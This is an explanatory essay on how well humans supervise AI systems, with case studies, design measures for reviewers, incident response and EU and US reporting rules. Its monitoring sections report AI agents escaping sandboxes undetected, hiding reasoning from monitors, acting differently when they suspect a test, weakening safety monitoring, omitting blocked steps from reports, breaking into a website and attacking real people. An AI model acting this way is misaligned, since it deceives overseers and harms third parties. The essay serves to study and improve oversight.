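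Neither analysis measures how often supervisors catch faults. Many of the experiments involved people writing or solving problems with AI, and some measured speed. The results do show that a customer can't assume a competent person working with a good system will outperform the system alone, so it has to test both arrangements.

### Losing the skill to take over

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a longer-term problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to handle whatever the machine can't. Operators who only watch get less practice, so their skills decline. Yet when they have to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge also noted that the first supervisors of an automated plant had often run it by hand, while later ones would lack that experience.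 The retailer's first reviewers may be former refund clerks, but their successors may never have decided a refund.

A 2025 study of colonoscopies found signs of such a decline among doctors. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out suspicious growths. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered only procedures that the doctors performed without AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

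Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these procedures (226 of 795) in the first period and 22.4% (145 of 648) in the second, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers still found a decline after adjusting for several other factors. But they did not assign doctors or patients at random, so the patients may have differed between the two periods in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

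A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but once the researchers adjusted for other factors, these doctors did no better or worse after the AI period than before it.

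The Norwegian trial had the advantage of following the same doctors through all three phases, but it doesn't rule out skill loss. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. It also counted polyps by size, while the Polish study counted adenomas. Skill loss is therefore a reasonable concern for hospitals, but the evidence for it in colonoscopy is mixed.

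*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make Bainbridge's problem worse. The user of an agent is often also its supervisor, so she has to judge its actions while trying to get her own work done. The agent produces plans, messages and tool calls faster than she can read them, so she starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passed its tests. As she does less of the work herself, she understands it less, which makes the next review harder.

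Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent to treat user approval as a sign of success, a tired supervisor's careless approvals enter the training data. The agent may then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that get more careless approvals. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings makes this plausible, though Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a risk, not something they have observed in a deployed agent.

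Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and relies on the user to authorise them. They also doubt that better explanations from agents would be enough, because judging an explanation takes the same skills that users are losing, and a fluent but wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust.

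Some of the evidence in this position paper comes from users' own reports or from studies of other tasks, such as writing essays. The Norwegian trial is a reason to doubt that skills always decline, and experienced users' frequent interruptions suggest that at least some of them stay involved. The argument is more convincing about attention during a long session, where the experiments with programmers and testers support it.

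### The Tempe crash

Supervisors can also fail because their employer gives them an unworkable job. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a public road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash and published its report in 2019. The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it never correctly predicted her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When it detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back its response for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. The driver got an alert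 0.2 seconds before impact.

The driver had been looking down at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity. It named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause.

The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months earlier. It had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving and relied on the safety driver to brake in emergencies. Cameras recorded the drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage. The NTSB found that Uber did too little to prevent automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a system that usually works.

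The driver was responsible for watching the road, and many people do that job without looking at a phone. But Uber designed a system that depended on her staying alert through hours when she usually had nothing to do, and the company had removed the colleague who might have noticed her attention slipping. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had only limited control over a "moral crumple zone".

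### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

Governments often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to supervise it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restrict decisions made solely by machines. Others let officials overrule the software or require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green objects that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, because they often follow bad advice and override good advice. He also argues that the policies then legitimise flawed systems. An agency can promise that an official will check each decision, and so introduce software that would be too unreliable to use alone. If the official misses an error, the agency and the vendor can blame the official.

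The retailer could make the same mistake. Suppose it would tolerate at most 50 wrong payments a day from an agent working alone. Because it has hired a reviewer, it accepts a cheaper agent that makes 200. If the reviewer catches 40% of them, 120 wrong payments still go out each day, more than twice what the retailer would have tolerated without her. She would have to catch 75% to bring the number down to 50.

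In Michigan, many of the fraud findings were wrong even though an employee had played some part in them.

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that the planned oversight works. He then wants the public to be able to review and approve that justification. He doesn't propose leaving the decisions to machines.

Defenders of human oversight accept much of this criticism but argue that it applies to badly designed oversight. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. The supervisor needs the power to change what the system does, and enough knowledge of the system and the situation to see when to use that power. She also needs intentions that fit the role and enough self-control, which fatigue can undermine, to act on what she knows.

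The Tempe driver met the first of these conditions, since she could brake and steer at any time. She met the second only partly, because she could have watched the road but the car gave her no useful warning. She failed the third, in a job that made sustained attention difficult. Her presence would still have satisfied a rule requiring a person behind the wheel.

The dispute is therefore largely about how often organisations can meet such conditions in practice, and at what cost. Green seems right to demand evidence in advance, because the experiments give no general detection rate that an agency or a retailer could rely on. But imperfect oversight can still be useful. The programmers who fixed 39% of the silent defects removed errors that would otherwise have stayed in the code. Supervisors like these make a system safer if their employer holds it to the same standards it would have to meet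 without them.

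## What improves a supervisor's chance of catching a fault?

People tire, and they tend to agree with a machine that is usually right. An employer can't change these tendencies, but it can change the supervisor's job. Mitchell and colleagues argue for more than 20 ways of doing this for AI agents but don't test them. Experiments with AI systems support having people judge a case before they see the machine's answer. Planting faults, limiting working time and having people practice without the machine are measures drawn mainly from airport screening and aviation, so it is less certain how well they work for people who supervise AI.

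### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A supervisor who sees the machine's answer first tends to start from it, an effect called anchoring. If she writes down her own judgement first, she can compare the two.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an online experiment about choosing ingredients for meals. Participants had to decide first, wait for the AI's suggestion, or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately got a suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may well pick a design that reduces it less.

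Judging first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

The retailer could hide the automated monitor's reasoning until the reviewer has judged the conversation herself. If this adds a minute to each of 74 alerts, it takes about an hour and a quarter a day. Doing the same for all 5,000 refunds would take 83 hours. A programmer can write down what the code should do before she looks at the agent's version, even though she can't write all the code herself. This gives her a test that doesn't depend on the agent.

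### Making failures visible

People notice a fault much more easily when a check flags it, so it helps if software compares every refund with the written rules and shows the reviewer any mismatch. But when a refund passes every check, the reviewer may be less careful about everything the rules don't cover.

The agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for such checks. In November 2026, OpenAI reported its own tests of two new models in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether a model behaves as intended, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

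A similar omission would be hard to spot in the retailer's chats. If the agent can't reach the courier's records, it might rely on yesterday's entry and tell a shopper that her parcel is on its way, and the conversation would look normal. The program that connects the agent to the courier should therefore log the failed request and show it to the reviewer. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, recommends treating everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protecting the systems that record its actions as carefully as other security systems.

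### Planting known faults

Many airports use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The software alerts a screener when she misses one, and her employer learns how many she catches. Anthropic used much the same method when it slipped a dangerous command into each tester's session, so planted faults can measure how well people supervise an AI agent. That experiment didn't test whether planting faults makes people better at supervising one.

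Practice with frequent faults might help supervisors catch rare ones. Some evidence comes from visual search, where people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007) that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards. The practice mostly made people more willing to report a target, which also increases false alarms.

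Suppose the retailer adds one invented violation to each day's alerts, and after 20 working days the reviewer has caught 12. Her true catch rate could be from about 40% to 80%. If she has caught 60 after 100 days, the range narrows to 50% to 70%. Measuring one reviewer this way therefore takes months, unless the retailer adds more invented violations or pools the results of several reviewers.

Catch rates also help to interpret other signs. If a reviewer used to spend three minutes on each alert and now spends one, she may have become faster or stopped reading, and her catch rate helps to show which. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missed faults should lead to a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that tracking catch rates is workplace surveillance, which a manager could use for performance reviews. Reviewers may then learn to recognise the planted cases instead of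 looking for real faults.

### Breaks, rotation and workload

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth found that people watching a moving pointer for rare double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. EU aviation rules normally let screeners look at X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. Under that rule, a job that keeps 11 reviewers busy all day would need 16 or 17, unless they do other useful work between sessions, such as answering shoppers.

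The evidence that breaks help people supervise AI agents is indirect. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which is consistent with fatigue but doesn't show that a break would restore their attention.

It may help more to give people less to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), computer scientists and psychologists supervised an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. These are impressions from four small workshops. A reviewer who looks only where she expects errors will also miss new kinds of error, so the retailer could have her spend most of the day on alerts and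 the last half hour on randomly chosen conversations.

### Practice without the system

Pilots keep flying by hand partly so that they can take over from the autopilot. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. Casner, Geven and colleagues then tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots could still handle the controls well, even if they rarely practised, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

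If the same is true of refund reviewers, they should practise deciding cases as well as operating the software. Each could spend about 40 minutes a week deciding 20 refund requests without seeing the agent's decisions, then compare her answers with a colleague's. The choice is harder in medicine, because the colonoscopy studies disagree about whether doctors lose skill, and practising without the AI may harm patients if it finds growths that doctors miss. Doctors can avoid this risk by practising on recordings, but that trains them only to recognise growths, not to handle the camera.

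### Authority to stop the system

Gaube and colleagues say that a supervisor needs both the understanding to see when to act and the control to do so. Rein cites a case in which OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour of one of the company's own agents within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the company did not stop the agent until about two and a half hours after that.

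At the retailer, the same delay would cost up to $20,000 if the agent were paying 200 wrong refunds an hour at $40 each. If the reviewer stops payments for an hour by mistake, about 200 shoppers get their money an hour late. Because a mistaken stop does much less harm than the delay, she should be able to stop payments without asking a manager. A hospital has to be more careful, since switching off a diagnostic system can delay treatment.

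She also needs to be willing to use this authority. If her bonus depends on how many refunds go out, or if her manager complains after each false alarm, she will hesitate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing such targets and separating supervisors from people who benefit when the agent's work gets approved. That separation may be impossible in a small company, because the only person who understands the task is often the one who wants it finished.

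### Approval only for actions that are hard to undo

An employer can save a supervisor's attention by requiring an agent to get approval only for steps that can't be undone. The best evidence for this, which is only suggestive, is that users of Anthropic's coding agent reject far more of its plans than of its permission requests.

The retailer would first have to sort the agent's actions by how easily they can be undone. It can cancel an unused voucher, but it can't take back a neighbour's phone number once the agent has shared it. Refunds are somewhere in between. Suppose 100 of the 5,000 daily refunds go to a different bank account from the one the shopper paid with, which would make them hard to recover. An employee can approve those 100 in a little over three hours, compared with 167 hours for all 5,000.

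Wrongly classing an action as permitted is dangerous because nobody checks permitted actions. In Anthropic's test, Claude was allowed to submit forms that weren't "destructive", and it sent the police a false tip. Small, reversible actions can also add up. For example, 2,000 mistaken $5 vouchers are easy to cancel, but only once someone notices them.

### Can automated monitors make up for human limits?

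An automated monitor reads everything and doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, but it allowed 116 dangerous commands, and people refused only six of those. If people and the monitor had missed commands independently, people would have refused about 16. People apparently tended to miss the same commands as the monitor, so combining the two helped less than you would expect from their separate rates.

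A monitor may have even more in common with the agent it watches. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. An excuse that convinces the agent may also convince its monitor. For example, one of Anthropic's monitors accepted a model's mistaken belief that it was in a simulation.

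AISI had a similar incident in its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, so a monitor from a different developer won't necessarily recognise that this reasoning is invalid.

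Monitors also generally do best when they can read everything a model generates, including the reasoning it writes while it works, according to *Monitoring Monitorability*. The paper found that reasoning alone was surprisingly useful compared with actions and final answers alone. But AISI's tests, published on 2 December 2026, suggest that written reasoning is becoming less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

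According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes. A monitor has less to read when a model can do more without writing. Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models do it in normal use.

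In another AISI test, models had to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the runs there. The monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

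Rein observes that current models still seem bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of traces in logs and written reasoning. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a researcher acting in place of a model got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort, though METR thinks this would be very hard for current models. But OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring in two cases.

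The retailer should still use an automated monitor, but add checks that work differently. A simple program can compare the agent's refunds with the bank's records. A former refund clerk may notice that parcels a courier marks as "delivered" have often been left at the depot, which is information neither model would have.

### Models that suspect a test

Planted faults and practice cases can also test the AI system itself, but the results may be misleading if the system behaves differently when it suspects a test. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test of whether it acts as its developer intends.

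In the worst case, this could make a test nearly useless. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of real cases but never when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of test cases. Testers will then see violations in only 0.04% of cases, 1/25 of the real rate. But a model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96% doesn't show that AISI's results were wrong.

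Anthropic looked for signs inside its models that they were treating a situation as a test and letting this influence an important choice. It found these signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic has said little about how this changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the effect.

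A customer has an advantage over a laboratory because it has records of real use. If the retailer's agent passes 99% of the required cases to staff in tests but only 95% in real conversations, the retailer should trust the 95% figure. The gap could have an ordinary cause, such as test cases that were too easy.

### Outside reviews of oversight

Two reviews in 2026 examined developers' claims about how well their own oversight works. The first concerned Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer didn't intend, was low as of July. Its reasons include that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the situations it considers.

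In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

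METR's review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR says no conclusions were changed. METR's reason for agreeing matters more than its agreement. If the risk is low because models can't yet do much harm covertly, the agreement will become less reassuring as models improve, and AISI's sandbox results suggest that they are improving.

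The second review examined a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that Gemini couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary abilities. One premise was that people under normal company oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are extremely good at hiding what they do. A model under similar oversight would then need the same skill, and DeepMind's tests suggested that Gemini didn't have it.

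In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) found that DeepMind had asserted this premise without demonstrating it. DeepMind described its support as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. The safety case also didn't specify what the oversight consisted of. The reviewers doubted the comparison because AI systems work faster than employees, can produce more than people can review, and may all make the same mistake at once.

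They offered two counterexamples in which nobody was hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The reviewers defined severe harm as a loss of more than $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, so the Knight Capital loss falls short of their own definition. But the CrowdStrike case still shows that ordinary oversight can fail to prevent a severe accident.

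The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or published it only as research. They praised the company for publishing it and said the gaps in it reflect the state of the whole field. Their review took six people about four months of work in total, so not every customer can commission one. But a customer can ask a developer how many planted faults its supervisors caught last month and how long they took to stop the system.

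## What has to happen once a fault is known?

Stopping the system is only the first step. Suppose a neighbour complains about unwanted calls, and the retailer finds in its records that the refund agent has given out neighbours' phone numbers in 100 conversations a day for the past 30 days, affecting about 3,000 neighbours. The retailer has to prevent further leaks, save the evidence, tell the neighbours, find and repair the cause, test the repair, and decide whether to put the agent back to work. The order matters because a repair made too early can destroy evidence, and people who hear about a leak late can do less about it.

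### From containment to restart

The retailer could contain the fault by switching the agent off, but its staff would then have to handle 100,000 conversations a day. If only 2,000 of these involve a parcel left with a neighbour, staff could take over just those. At four minutes each, that would take about 133 hours a day, or 17 eight-hour shifts. A filter that blocks phone numbers would be far cheaper, but it might miss a number that the agent writes out in words. While the cause is unknown, it's safer to restrict the agent too much and lift some of the restrictions later.

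Before anyone changes the agent, someone should save the affected conversations, along with the delivery records, instructions and model version behind them. If the retailer normally deletes chats after 30 days, it must pause deletion at once or lose the earliest cases. The developer may also need to keep its own logs. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the developer of a high-risk system who is investigating a serious incident to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Installing a new version may alter evidence that suspending the system would leave intact.

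The neighbours need to know what the agent disclosed and to whom, so that they can block a caller or go to the police. They can do this without knowing why it happened, so the retailer shouldn't wait for an explanation before telling them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives the retailer 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The retailer must also tell the neighbours if the risk to them is high. OpenAI took far longer than 72 hours to report that its agent had broken into the Medicare website. The Australian agency heard of it 83 days after it happened. The developer needs to know too, because other retailers' agents may have the same fault.

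A prompt report can still mislead. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to the vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA, left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million to settle NHTSA's case over the reports.

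To find the cause, the retailer can replay saved conversations and change one thing at a time. Suppose it replays 100 conversations in which the agent leaked a phone number. With the current set-up, the agent leaks it again in 90. With last month's instructions it does so in 88, but with last month's model in only 8, so the model update probably triggered the fault. The leak was possible only because the delivery records contained phone numbers that the agent didn't need. If the retailer restores the old model but leaves the numbers in the records, the next update may cause the same leak.

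The retailer could quickly repair the fault by instructing the agent never to give out phone numbers, but the agent might then refuse to tell shoppers the courier's hotline. The retailer therefore has to test ordinary requests as well as the ones that went wrong. It also has to run enough tests to show that the leak rate has fallen. The agent leaked numbers in 100 of 2,000 relevant conversations a day, or 5%. By the rule of three, 60 tests without a leak show only that the rate is now below about 5%. To show that it is below one leak a day, the retailer needs 6,000 tests without a leak.

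The retailer should set its conditions for a restart before the test results arrive, because every day of manual work makes it more tempting to accept a weak result. The person who decides on the restart shouldn't be the one whose budget pays for the extra staff. The agent could then restart with 1% of conversations, which would include about 20 neighbour parcels a day. If the repair had achieved nothing, the chance of three days without a leak would be about 5%. Someone has to keep checking after that, since most of the school-bus incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo's software fix.

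### Rollback, recall and correction

How quickly a repair reaches everyone depends on who controls the software. The table compares three common remedies, with deadlines from US law.

| | Hosted model | Car software | Medical device software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual remedy | Rollback to an earlier version | Recall, often through an online update | Correction, often through an update |
| Who has to act | The developer | The manufacturer, and sometimes the owner | The manufacturer, and often the hospital or patient |
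| Deadline for telling the regulator | No general one | Five working days after the manufacturer determines that there is a safety defect | Ten working days after starting a correction meant to reduce a health risk |
| Main weakness | The old version's faults return | Cars may keep driving with the old software | Some users may never install the update |

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, so the developer can replace it for everyone at once. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. A developer can't replace a model that customers have downloaded, because it doesn't control their copies. Like an update, a rollback can break a customer's product, for example if the retailer has already adapted its payment program to the new model's notes.

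A recall of car software usually means updating the cars, not sending them back to the factory. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its vehicles (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). Cruise ran the cars itself and had already suspended its driverless service, so it could update them before they drove without a human again. A manufacturer that has sold its cars depends on the owners to install the update, and they may keep driving until they do.

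Medical devices usually take longer to correct. In 2024 the insulin-pump maker Tandem recalled a version of its phone app (ordinary software, not AI) because repeated crashes could drain the pump's battery. Patients kept their pumps but had to install a new version of the app. A major change to a device may also need new clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the agency has approved a plan for such changes in advance. The FDA can use this time to check that the repair is safe, but patients may have to rely on the faulty version or do without the device while they wait.

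### Why a repair doesn't undo the harm

Rolling back a faulty system doesn't undo the harm it has already done. Shoppers who were given the neighbours' phone numbers still have them, and someone who left a job because GPT-4o had praised a bad business idea didn't get the job back when OpenAI restored the old model.

Money is easier to return, if the organisation can find the people it owes. If the retailer's agent wrongly refused 30 shoppers a day for 60 days, and each was owed $40, it owes 1,800 shoppers a total of $72,000. The retailer should search its records for them, because many will have accepted the refusal and won't complain. It also has to correct any copies of the decision. A shopper whom the agent wrongly marked as dishonest may still be marked that way in another company's fraud database.

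Michigan stopped letting the software make fraud findings by itself in 2015, but the state had already taken money from people's wages and tax refunds, and some of them had gone bankrupt. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement seven years later, in 2022, which was too late to restore the homes and credit records that people had lost.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties on oversight and incidents apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, while Annex I covers products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the retailer's duties would come mostly from data protection and consumer law.

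| Article | Who | Main duty | Starting date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developer | Design the system so that people can oversee it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 26 | Customer | Assign supervisors, monitor the system, report risks and keep logs | Same as Article 14 |
| 72 | Developer | Monitor the system after release according to a written plan | 2 August 2026 |
| 73 | Developer | Report and investigate serious incidents | 2 August 2026 |

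Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to enable supervisors to understand a system's limits and notice anomalies, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In the version published by activeMind.legal, another law firm, supervisors must be able to override an output and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. Developers must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on developers doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. Even a well-designed warning can fail if a hospital gives its staff only 15 seconds per scan.

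The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the customer's duties. Supervisors must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the customer has reason to believe that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the developer and the authorities without undue delay and stop using the system. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the developer. If it can't reach the developer, the duties in Article 73 pass to the customer. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) reports that, under the Commission's draft guidance, the duties would pass after 24 hours without an answer.

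A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the developer must report it as soon as a link to the AI system is established or reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a critical infrastructure failure or a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The developer must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, while the authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. For medical devices, the reporting duty covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because separate EU rules already require reports of deaths and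 injuries.

It is hard to say which of these duties apply in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Articles 14 and 26 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but it didn't postpone Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology rules, therefore lists both as applicable since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in *Article 113*.

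But the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. It also exempts operators of systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Developers and customers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. These provisions suggest that few if any companies have to file an Article 73 report yet. The amendment doesn't state this explicitly, so a careful developer might report a death anyway. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plans under Article 72.

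The exemption could discourage thorough repairs, because a developer that redesigns an old system may have to meet all the high-risk requirements, while one that fixes it with a small patch may keep the exemption.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a clearer duty, because the chapter of the EU AI Act that covers those models has applied since August 2025. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes Article 55, which requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has added that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

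### US reporting rules

The United States has no general law on AI incidents, so the duty to report depends on the product and the state. NHTSA requires crash reports through a standing order, revised in June 2025 according to the table. The FDA's rules cover medical devices whether or not they use AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the largest models.

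| Rule | What triggers a report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, automated vehicles | A crash within 30 seconds of the system's use that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist | Five days |
| NHTSA, less serious crashes of driverless cars | Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | Monthly |
| FDA, device manufacturers | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it happened again | 30 days, or five working days if urgent action is necessary |
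| FDA, hospitals | A death or serious injury that the device may have caused | Ten working days |
| California, frontier developers | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |

California's definition is narrow. It includes loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights, that causes death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. The break-in at the Medicare website injured nobody, so it probably wouldn't have required a report unless it involved that kind of deception.

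### Liability

The EU's revised product liability directive should make it easier for people harmed by a faulty AI system to get compensation. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

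A claim is hard to prove when the manufacturer holds all the records. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. A manufacturer can be liable for faults that arise after the sale because of its updates or its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

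The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. A patient injured by a faulty device could claim under it, but a shopper whose $40 refund never arrived would have to rely on other law.

### What the rules leave out

Most of these duties start only after someone is harmed. If a driverless car narrowly misses a child, no crash report is due, and the near miss isn't a serious incident under the AI Act's definition unless it breaches someone's rights. The FDA's rule for manufacturers is better because it includes malfunctions that would be likely to cause serious harm if they happened again. Hospitals don't have to report such malfunctions, although they are often the first to notice them.

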